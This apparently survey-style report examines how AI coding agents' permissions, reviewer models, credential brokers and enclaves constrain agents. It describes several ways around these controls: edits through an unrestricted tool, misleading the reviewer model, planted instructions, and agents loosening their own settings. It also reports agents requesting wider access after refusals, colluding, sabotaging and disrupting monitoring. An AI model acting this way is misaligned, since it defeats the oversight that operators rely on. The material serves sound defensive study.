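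The search found one way around the floor, which covers only `config_set`. The floor treats switching on a command line as an ordinary capability change, but an agent with a command line can edit the manifest directly, like any other file. Under the paper's own rule, a capability counts as scope if it lets the agent change a protected field by another route, but the software doesn't yet apply that rule to the command line. When a user pressed Luna to stop refusing a command, it switched on the command line in all five valid passes. That didn't change any protected field, but after a restart the agent would have had the means to change all six. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara was meant to uncover this kind of indirect control. Hossain and Mahmud propose enforcing the same rule when the runtime loads the manifest, but they haven't built that check. They also designed the runtime,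 the requests and the floor themselves, so it would be valuable for someone else to repeat the work on different software.

Surapani and colleagues suggest a different defence, which ties an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its configuration. The agent could still edit its settings, but any change to the configuration would invalidate its credentials until somebody authorised it again. They offer this as a research direction. One difficulty is that an agent's configuration includes instructions in ordinary language, which are hard to fingerprint in a meaningful way.

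A smaller experiment in Hossain and Mahmud's paper isolated the effect of letting an agent release itself from a restriction. Their runtime can start an agent in a read-only phase, with five tools for reading and one for leaving the phase. On 24 tasks that called for a read or no action as the first step, Luna scored 91.7% with the exit tool and 100% without it. Every mistake it made with the tool was to leave the phase when it should have done nothing. But there were only four mistakes in 48 cases, and removing the tool slightly lowered Llama's score. The comparison also left out thirteen tasks that require writing, which an agent without the exit tool can't complete unless someone else ends the read-only phase.

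## How do current permission systems decide who may change the rules?

Hossain and Mahmud tested their own runtime, but commercial coding agents have the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both keep many of their rules in text files on the developer's computer, where the agent also works. Each product therefore needs a way to let the agent edit project files without letting it change the rules that limit it.

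### How Claude Code handles a request

Suppose the ticket company's agent runs in Claude Code and writes a command that would release a new version to production. According to Anthropic's documentation, the runtime goes through these steps until one of them settles the matter:

1. If the company has installed a *hook*, a program of its own that inspects tool calls, the hook runs and can block the command.
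2. The runtime checks the deny, ask and allow rules, in that order.
3. If no rule matches but the command only reads, it runs.
4. Otherwise the session's *permission mode* decides. In Manual mode the runtime asks a person. In auto mode it asks a *reviewer model*, a separate AI model that approves or refuses the agent's actions.

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions, and its reviewer blocks production releases unless the user has clearly authorised them. If the company wants the on-call engineer to decide every time, it can write an ask rule for the release command, since ask rules trigger a prompt even in auto mode. The runtime goes back to asking a person after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, as Anthropic explains.

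When the sandbox is on, the runtime by default ignores an ask rule that covers the whole command line and runs sandboxed commands without a prompt. An ask rule for a particular command still works. Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for the general prompt, which is reasonable if the sandbox is tight but might surprise a developer who wrote the rule to see every command.

### Who can write Claude Code's rules

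The rules come from four places:

| Settings | Who normally writes them | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | The organisation's administrator | The organisation's users |
| User | The developer | All her projects |
| Project | Anyone who can change the shared code repository | Everyone who works on that project |
| Local | The developer, often by answering prompts | Her own sessions in one project |

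No other level can override a managed rule, and a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other. If the ticket company's administrator forbids the deletion of databases, an engineer can add further bans but can't lift that one. Everyone listed in the table can therefore restrict the agent further, but nobody can remove a limit that somebody else has set.

The same asymmetry applies when a developer opens a project for the first time. A stranger could publish a repository whose settings file allows dangerous commands, so the runtime lists the file's allow rules but ignores them until the developer says she trusts the folder. It applies the file's deny and ask rules immediately, because they can only add restrictions.

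This suspicion of project files seems justified. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories and found that 10.1% were exact copies of files in independent repositories. Most of the copying crossed organisational boundaries. Fewer than 1% of the files declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub Actions, a service for automating software builds. The 1% figure is uncertain because it rests on 31 correctly identified cases, and public repositories wouldn't show a company's managed settings.

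Developers also write rules without opening a settings file. When the runtime prompts a developer to approve a command, she can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for every future session in the repository. This changes the policy, though she may think she is only approving a command. The saved rule covers only what the prompt showed her, which limits the damage, but rules that people write by hand can be much broader. The OpenAI users who allowed every command beginning with "python" had very little left to approve. Claude Code's auto mode suspends allow rules this broad when it starts and restores them when it ends.

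Claude Code can change its own rules, but only if the user or the reviewer model agrees. It keeps a list of *protected paths*, which includes its own settings folders, the files that run when a command line opens, and the stored copy of the organisation's managed settings. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve a write to these paths in advance. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve the write, and in auto mode it sends the write to the reviewer model.

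This is a weaker protection than Hossain and Mahmud's containment floor, which rejects the change no matter who requests it. It also depends on people reading the prompt carefully. When the agent wants to edit a file in the project's settings folder, the prompt can include an option to allow all edits to that folder for the rest of the session. An engineer who chooses this option, perhaps to avoid more prompts, lets the agent change the project's permission rules.

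Operators can make the protection stricter. One optional setting blocks edits to settings files in every mode, but only edits made with the agent's three file-editing tools. If a session is started in restricted mode, the reviewer model cannot approve writes to protected paths.

Deny rules don't always take priority either. Users can install *mods*, add-ons that can approve or refuse tool calls. On a computer with no managed settings and no company login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. Claude Code can also write mods for its user, and Anthropic protects the folder where Claude Code saves them. Without that protection, an agent might write a mod that approves calls its deny rules refuse.

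A more basic weakness of file rules is that an agent can sometimes do through one tool what another has refused. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this in experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, where access checks belonged to individual tools. Limits that must hold therefore need the sandbox, as with rules that match a command's text. The paper also compared coding agents with operating systems and found that agents lacked 65 of the 116 mechanisms on its list, most of them protections.

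### Codex relies on the sandbox first

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three levels of access. In `read-only` mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, the default for local work, it can also edit files in the project's folder and run routine commands there. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the limits on file and network access. Every program the agent starts inherits the same limits, so a test script can't access anything that the agent's own commands can't.

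While the ticket company's agent builds and tests the site inside its workspace, nobody reviews individual commands. Releasing the site requires network access to the cloud provider, which crosses the sandbox boundary. If the company has a rule for commands beginning with particular words, that rule allows the command, prompts for approval or forbids it. Otherwise the approval policy applies. Under `on-request`, the runtime pauses and sends the request to the user, or to a reviewer model if the user has chosen one. The `untrusted` policy requires approval for every command outside a trusted set, and `never` turns the prompts off.

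The developer can change all of these settings from a menu or in a file called `config.toml`. Her employer can limit her choices through *requirements*, which an administrator enforces and users can't override. OpenAI (2026) uses this method on its own staff. Its requirements permit only the two narrower sandbox modes, so an employee can't select full access. They also block some internet addresses, let the agent reach a list of expected ones, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

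Whether the agent can change `config.toml` depends mainly on the sandbox, which sets where the agent may write and which paths stay protected. In `workspace-write` mode, the agent's commands can't alter a settings file outside the writable folders. In `danger-full-access` mode, the agent can edit whatever the developer's account can edit. An administrator who forbids full access therefore also protects the other settings.

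### Turning the prompts off

Both products also let people switch the prompts off, which can leave the agent either restricted or almost unrestricted, depending on the settings. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses every action that would have needed a prompt, so an unattended agent can do only what somebody approved beforehand. Its `bypassPermissions` mode lets almost everything run. In Codex, `never` combined with `workspace-write` keeps the agent inside its sandbox with no way to ask for more access, while `never` combined with `danger-full-access` gives it access to the whole computer.

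Anthropic restricts who can turn on `bypassPermissions`. A person has to enable it when starting the session, and on Linux and macOS the runtime will not start in this mode with system administrator rights, except inside a recognised sandbox. Setting the mode in a project's settings file or local settings file has no effect, so a downloaded repository cannot turn it on. An administrator can disable it for everyone. In auto mode, the reviewer by default also stops the agent from launching another agent with approvals switched off, so it cannot easily create a helper with more freedom than it has.

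Deny rules still apply in `bypassPermissions` mode, but the mode skips the prompt for writes to protected paths, which include the files that contain the developer's deny rules. Unless another setting blocks the edit, the agent can therefore change the rules meant to constrain it. Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the host. This advice makes sense because the container then limits what the agent can do, and the agent can't change those limits by editing a settings file.

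### Keeping the credentials somewhere else

A cloud provider sees a request with a credential, often a human's, but can't see any of these rules. Li and colleagues point out that a coding agent runs by default with the full authority of the person whose account it uses. If the ticket company's engineer has logged in to the cloud as an administrator, the agent's commands may be able to use her login. The provider then can't tell her requests from the agent's. Helper agents also inherit the permissions of the agent that started them.

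The company could give the agent its own account with fewer rights, but the agent would still need a token to use it. Tokens tend to end up in files, where any program that can read the file can copy them. About 3% of the configuration files in Madatha's sample contained text that looked like a credential.

A *credential broker* is a separate service that keeps the token and uses it on the agent's behalf, so the agent can use the token without having custody of it. To release version 214 of the ticket site, the agent sends the broker a request naming the operation and the version. The broker identifies the agent, for example from the session that sent the request, and checks whether a policy allows that agent to release to this site. If so, the broker adds the token, calls the cloud provider and returns the result to the agent.

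When a tool needs to hold a token itself, a broker can issue one that expires after, say, ten minutes and works only for releases to the ticket site. The agent could still leak the token, but it would be useless to a thief who found it in a log the next morning. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that would issue all of an agent's access this way. The agent would declare what it intends to do and receive a narrow, temporary grant. Auditors could later compare the declaration with what the agent did.

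Either arrangement would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion. With a broker, the agent would have had no token to find, and a token limited to its intended use, managing web domains, would not have let the agent delete the database.

Brokers don't prevent misuse of a call that the policy permits. An agent with permission to release new versions could release one that charges every customer twice, and the broker would pass on the request. A planted instruction that can't make the agent reveal the token might still make it request the wrong release. A short expiry time helps little here, because an agent with a valid token can do serious damage in seconds.

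A broker's value depends largely on how narrowly its policy defines the operations it allows. A broker that attaches the token to any request it receives does little more than prevent the token from being copied, whereas one that accepts only "release a version that passed its tests" also prevents deletions, changes to user accounts and the release of untested code. Somebody has to write and maintain that policy, and it needs the same protection from the agent as a permission file does. The broker also holds a powerful, long-lived credential, which makes it an attractive target.

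OpenAI takes a simpler precaution with the credentials that Codex uses to sign in to OpenAI and to outside tools. It stores them in the operating system's keyring, an encrypted store for passwords, instead of in ordinary files, and accepts logins only through the company's own workspace. A keyring protects credentials less than a broker on another machine would, because programs on the same computer receive the secret itself.

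### Logs and backups need separate credentials

The deployment agent sometimes needs to change the production database, for example to add a column for a new ticket type. If the credential for that job can also delete the backups, one mistake can destroy both the data and its backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping the recovery path outside the *failure domain*, meaning everything that a single fault or stolen credential can reach. In practice, a backup service with its own account should copy the data out, and no credential the agent can reach should be able to delete the copies.

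Jarmak also notes that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on a credential whose theft would ruin the recovery. An engineer who restores last night's backup has shown that the backup is readable. To learn whether the agent could delete it, she would have to try deleting a test copy with every credential the agent can reach and confirm that each attempt fails.

Logs need the same separation, since an investigator can't rely on a log that the agent could have changed. Li and colleagues list five problems for which no operating-system defence carries over, and one is that the agent writes its own audit log. OpenAI supports exporting Codex's records to separate logging systems. The records include users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and network requests that the policy allowed or blocked. The program that sends these records needs permission to add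 entries but not to change or delete them.

A log that an agent can't reach can still be incomplete. In Jing's system, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error message when two processes wrote to the log at once, and 31.32% disappeared with eight processes. Jing eliminated the losses by making the processes write one at a time, which made each write about 4.5 times slower.

### Separating the agent from the approval

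Jing's experiment combined several of these protections and measured how much each contributed. The system has four roles. The AI agent is the planner, and it proposes an action. A policy gate allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. If the person doesn't answer in time, the gate refuses the action. An executor runs the actions that pass, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules. The whole implementation has 1,635 lines of code, few enough for a person to check, as Anderson required.

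As in L3M, each of Jing's approvals covers only the exact bytes that were examined. Jing's gate and executor both recompute the file's fingerprint before it runs. Each approval also works only once. The executor marks it as used, so the agent can't use it again to release a later version.

Jing added both properties after tests showed they were needed. An early version of the gate fingerprinted the description of the action but not the file. In two of seven trials with an altered file, the system deleted a decoy it should have protected. A later version did not limit approvals to a single use, and it blocked only 77.8% of the agent's attempts to reuse them. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%. Design reviews had missed both faults.

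The benchmark's 313 cases include ordinary tasks, openly dangerous operations, disguised dangerous operations, attempts to tamper with approvals, and deliberate breakdowns of the system. The attack rates below come from 117 disguised operations that could run, and the refusal rates come from 54 ordinary tasks.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
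| No protection | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox alone caused the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%, because nothing else changed between those two configurations. Checking the file's bytes made no difference to the disguised attacks, but it raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The two mechanisms therefore cover different attacks, and an operator who chose between them based on the headline figure would lose useful protection.

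The sandbox also caused refusals. The gate permitted work in the project's folder and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's own folder. Six of the 54 ordinary tasks ran into the sandbox's limits after the gate had approved them. The mismatch probably caused some of these refusals, and an operator might avoid those by aligning the two sets of folders.

For comparison, Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra a written instruction to seek approval before anything dangerous and asked them to rule on 150 of the cases, five times each. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations. They gave the same answer all five times in only about 50% to 70% of cases, depending on the model.

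In calculating the 78.1% figure, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would answer its own request. A model that followed the instruction and asked could therefore still count as having permitted the operation. The figure is a fair estimate of what happens when nobody else holds the approval key, but it doesn't show how often models ignored the instruction. The same convention applies to the architecture's own results. Its closest counterpart to the 78.1% is probably its false-allow rate of 23.0%, which is a much weaker result than 7.7%.

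The results may also not carry over to other settings, because Jing designed both the system and the benchmark and ran them on a single Windows computer. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect, but they weren't the five that the simulation had predicted, so the close agreement between the two rates is partly luck. One of the attacks that took effect deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, which the sandbox should have prevented.

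The experiment also assumes that the agent can't modify the gate, the policy or the log, so it measures how well the gate works once an operator has put it out of the agent's reach. During a run without the sandbox, two of the test attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing had to restore.

Jing didn't measure what happens when the agent can ask a person for wider access. In an unattended run, an agent asked for more access on its own initiative after a refusal, and the system denied the request because nobody was there to approve it. If an engineer had been present, the outcome would have depended on how convincing the agent was and how closely she read the request.

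## Can one AI approve what another AI asks to do?

When an agent in Claude Code or Codex requests permission to go beyond its limits, a reviewer model now often decides instead of a person. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. OpenAI released its equivalent, auto-review, in April. This is probably the most common way an AI system already holds a control meant to constrain AI systems.

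### How closely people read approval prompts

By August 2026, users of Claude Code were rejecting only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent showed them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most permission requests are harmless, and OpenAI's reviewer rejects only about 1%, so the 3% doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. A better test of whether people read the requests is to insert one they ought to refuse.

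Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built coding environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The reviewer model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline called *approval fatigue*. The reviewer's rate didn't change. Fatigue can't fully explain why the testers approved so many dangerous commands, because they approved more than four in five even early in a session.

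One problem is that an approval prompt shows a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because users had let everything run without prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, in which case studying the command more closely doesn't help. For example, deleting a table of ticket sales is harmless if somebody has already copied it.

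Asking a person for approval more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a person is more likely to approve a malicious action if a guard interrupts her hundreds of times than if it interrupts her five times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out. Past approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so the approvals a system learned from might reflect their fatigue.

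The paid testers had no data of their own to lose, so an engineer guarding a live customer database would presumably do better than 13.6%. But many developers have stopped using the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and a reviewer model would give these users a check they don't currently have.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Suppose the ticket company's engineer tells her agent to tidy up the old releases and prepare version 214. The agent can read files and edit most of the project without review, because version control lets the engineer inspect the edits later. The runtime sends everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, unless a permission rule already allows or blocks the action.

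Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two stages of review. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons at length in the second stage before deciding, which clears most of the false alarms.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions. The runtime withholds the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue that the user has already agreed. It also withholds tool output so that instructions planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer. Without that output, though, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent trying to delete a release by name found the name in a list or made it up. When Anthropic showed the reviewer the withheld text, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages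 as well as the agent's messages and tool output, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

If the agent now tries to delete every old release from the company's cloud storage, the reviewer should block it, because mass deletion there is on the default list of blocked actions. The runtime tells the agent why and lets it continue with something safer. The engineer can overrule the refusal, but a general "you can delete things" is not enough. According to *Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for the product, she has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and her approval normally covers only that action. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the runtime refuses the action.

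### How auto-review differs

Codex's AI reviewer sees only the requests that would otherwise have waited for a person's approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

The reviewer is a Codex agent that can run read-only checks when it lacks a fact. It reads the main agent's visible messages and tool output, but not its hidden reasoning. This lets it check where the name of a release came from, but also lets a persuasive agent or a planted instruction influence it. In testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

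After a refusal, the agent has to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. The agent's turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped for the user three times. Three interruptions instead of 720 is consistent with OpenAI's figure of roughly 200 times fewer.

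The approval rate of around 99% measures convenience more than safety. OpenAI calculated it on requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and if users approved them without reading, the reviewer's agreement proves little. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The second rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. They say this was mainly because the reviewer didn't rate the extra cases as serious enough to refuse.

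### How often the reviewer is wrong

Tests of auto mode have given very different results. The least favourable come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test.

| Test of auto mode | Actions | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' ordinary tool calls, March 2026 | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Employees' sessions in which the agent overreached, March 2026 | 52 | 17% | – |
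| Synthetic attempts to leak data, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, April 2026 | 253 | 81.0% | 31.9% of those that reached the reviewer |
| Dangerous commands from the study of testers, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% | – |

Much of the difference probably comes from how clear the cases were. The commands in the August study were obviously dangerous. Ji and colleagues wrote tasks that made the user's aim clear but left open what the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. They present their result as reflecting a different workload, not as a contradiction of Anthropic's figures.

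In their test, 36.8% of the actions never reached the reviewer because they were edits to files in the project. For instance, when the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents got the same effect by editing the files that record a system's state. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it, so the unreviewed edits explain only part of the result. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April, and these rates may have improved.

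The misses in Anthropic's own test followed a similar pattern, in which the reviewer usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. The second stage of review seems to make this mistake more common. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, while the full process missed 17%. However, adding the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. The 17% figure is very uncertain because it represents about nine actions out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

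Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the study of testers, but it's weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

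### Would a second model make the same mistakes?

A second check helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose an agent wrongly judges an action acceptable with probability *p*, and a reviewer does so with probability *q*. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the probability that both are wrong is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If the AI making a request and the AI reviewing it are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases. That figure rises to 2.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and to 7.9% if the correlation is 0.77. In the last case, the reviewer misses about four in five of the requesting AI's errors.

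The value of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which measured how closely the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini matched on 568 questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people. These are older models, and forecasting is a different skill from judging commands, so the number only illustrates the problem. Still, the three models came from three different developers, which suggests that buying the reviewer from another company may not fix it. A reviewer from the agent's own family might be worse still, because *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that two such models share their architecture, training data and reward signal.

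However, that paper's objection applies to a reviewer that sees only the agent's code. Auto mode's reviewer can compare an action with the user's messages and a list of things to block. Trębacz and colleagues argue that optimising the main agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer has no task to finish.

The study of testers gives some idea of whether a person's mistakes would be more independent. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of all dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person clicking through prompts adds almost nothing, though an attentive expert would surely add more.

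The errors about consent are harder to dismiss. In these cases, an agent treats a vague request as permission to do something drastic, and the reviewer often agrees. Both models may share a blind spot, or the wording may be hard to interpret. The published results don't separate the two explanations.

### Approvals inside a team of agents

Agents might also get approval through one another. If the deployment agent starts a helper and tells it to wipe the old releases, that instruction takes the place of the user's message in the helper's session, and the deletion looks authorised. Anthropic has a reviewer check the task before the helper starts, each action the helper takes, and its final report. If something in the report looks wrong, the runtime still delivers the report, but with a warning. By default, the reviewer also stops an agent from approving its own pull request, or from sending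 keystrokes to its own interface to change its permissions.

These checks cover the routes that Anthropic's engineers have thought of. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) found collusion and sabotage, as well as ordinary coordination failures, in experiments with groups of Claude agents. In October, OpenAI revised its own review check after two internal runs disrupted monitoring (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk*, 2026). Going back to human approval isn't realistic for the largest teams, such as the 1,000 agents described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026).

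Teams of AI agents can behave less safely than single agents even when no agent is trying to evade anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers on the same tasks, with all agents running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss.

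Teams caught a smaller share of cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two others, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. But on a second task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent.

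Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues made each piece of work wait for approval from a dedicated reviewer, a fellow programmer or the manager. The gap mostly remained, even when they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

The researchers attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem or passed it on. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The explanation fitted the news recommender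 less well.

Naming a safety lead worked better than adding reviewers. The manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it change any file. This helped with most models on the sepsis task, and combining it with a written safety specification brought the teams up to the level of single agents with all five models. On the recommender, the combination only partly closed the gap for one model. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that having a designated leader and clearly stated priorities also helped agents that shared a budget.

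The sepsis experiment used only Claude models, and its reviewers judged finished pieces of work, not requests for permission. But the same problem could easily arise with approvals. If one model approves each command in a release and no model is responsible for the whole release, every command may look fine even though the new site charges customers twice. The ticket company should probably make one reviewer responsible for checking the complete version before it goes live. The safety lead in the experiment had authority to repair the team's work, which is different from authority to change the team's permissions.

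### Who tests the reviewer?

Most of the favourable figures come from the companies that sell the agents, and an agent that stops less often is worth more to customers. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. *Ajar* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code, so outsiders can test it only inside Claude Code. OpenAI has published the code and default policy for auto-review.

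Anthropic did commission outside tests. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%, across attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it hadn't. Another company, Trajectory Labs, planted instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each scenario ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review.

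The zero is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed. The comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access. The sandbox and the reviewer together prevented about two thirds of those successes.

The programmer Simon Willison responded that he wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later in August a security researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials.

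### Approving an action and writing the policy

In both products, the reviewer can approve requests but has no formal power to change its approval policy, because people write it. A wrong approval can still be disastrous, but a wrong policy change affects every later request of the same kind.

Auto mode's policy consists of written instructions in the developer's own settings and those of her employer. Anthropic's runtime ignores any such policy in the project's shared settings, much as it ignores an untrusted project's allow rules. Some prohibitions are soft, which means a specific request from the developer overrides them. She can get around the hard ones only by leaving auto mode or running the command herself. Exceptions in her settings can also override her employer's soft prohibitions, so a company that wants an absolute ban should write a deny rule instead. In Codex, developers can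 write their own policy for the reviewer, but a policy from their employer takes precedence.

Claude Code doesn't fully separate approving from administering in a few places. For example, the reviewer can approve an agent's edits to the agent's own settings. Under the default policy, the reviewer should block changes to the agent's permissions, but a user's request can clear some blocks, and the reviewer misreads consent most often. The reviewer also takes account of the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md. That file isn't on Anthropic's list of protected files, so an agent can probably edit some of the text that its reviewer will read.

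Claude Code can also draft new policy entries based on the project and the agent's recent commands. It offers to do this after the reviewer has blocked several actions. The user accepts or rejects the whole draft, so a person still makes the final decision, but by then she may mainly want the refusals to stop.

Companies that use auto mode tend to leave the most consequential approvals to people. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he checks each call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Under this approach, the ticket company would let the reviewer approve work on the staging site and send each production release to the on-call engineer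 for approval.

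## Can a secure enclave keep the keys safe from both the agent and its operator?

The runtimes, credential brokers and reviewer models described so far all run on ordinary computers, where an administrator can read the memory and change the programs. If the ticket company keeps its production credential on a rented server, the company's administrators, the cloud provider's staff or an agent that has gained administrator rights can copy it. Special hardware can prevent this by keeping the key, or the whole program that uses it, where even an administrator can't read it. The same hardware can also lock out the operator, and a few developers have used it to do so.

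### Keys that a program can use but not copy

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A *hardware security module* is a device that generates and stores private keys and signs messages with them, but has no command for releasing them. Many laptops contain a small chip that does a similar job, and cloud providers rent out larger modules. One reply to *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, recommends such a cloud service for agents that handle cryptocurrency. The agent asks the service to sign each transaction and never receives the key.

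Like a credential broker, the service prevents theft but not misuse. An agent that takes over an authorised program can obtain any number of signatures.

A secure enclave protects a program as well as its keys. The processor encrypts part of the memory and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading it. Early enclaves held a single small program. Current server chips from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and Nvidia offers similar protection for the chips that run AI models. An enclave can therefore hold a policy engine or an entire agent. But an enclave runs whatever code somebody loads into it, including any bugs, whereas people can thoroughly check the few fixed operations that a hardware security module performs.

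### One attested key release

Since nobody can look inside a running enclave, people need another way to find out what it contains. Attestation provides this. The AI company Nous Research lists the four most important parts of an attestation from an Intel machine:

- a *measurement*, which is a hash of the virtual machine's image and start-up settings
- a space for data that the program chooses
- the hardware configuration, which indicates whether the machine's built-in software is a version known to be secure
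- a chain of signatures that leads back to Intel

Suppose the ticket company wants its release program to use the production key on a rented server. A separate key service holds the key and hands it over as follows:

1. An engineer reviews and builds the release program, and enters its measurement in the key service's list of approved programs.
2. The rented server loads the program into an enclave. The hardware takes the measurement itself, so the program can't lie about it.
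3. The program creates a temporary key pair. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public half, but only the private half, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
4. The key service sends a random number it has never used before. The program obtains an attestation that covers this number and its temporary public key.
5. The key service checks that the signatures lead back to Intel, that the hardware is up to date, that the measurement is on the approved list, and that the random number is the one it just sent. The last check stops anyone from reusing an old attestation.
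6. The key service encrypts the production key with the temporary public key and sends it to the program.

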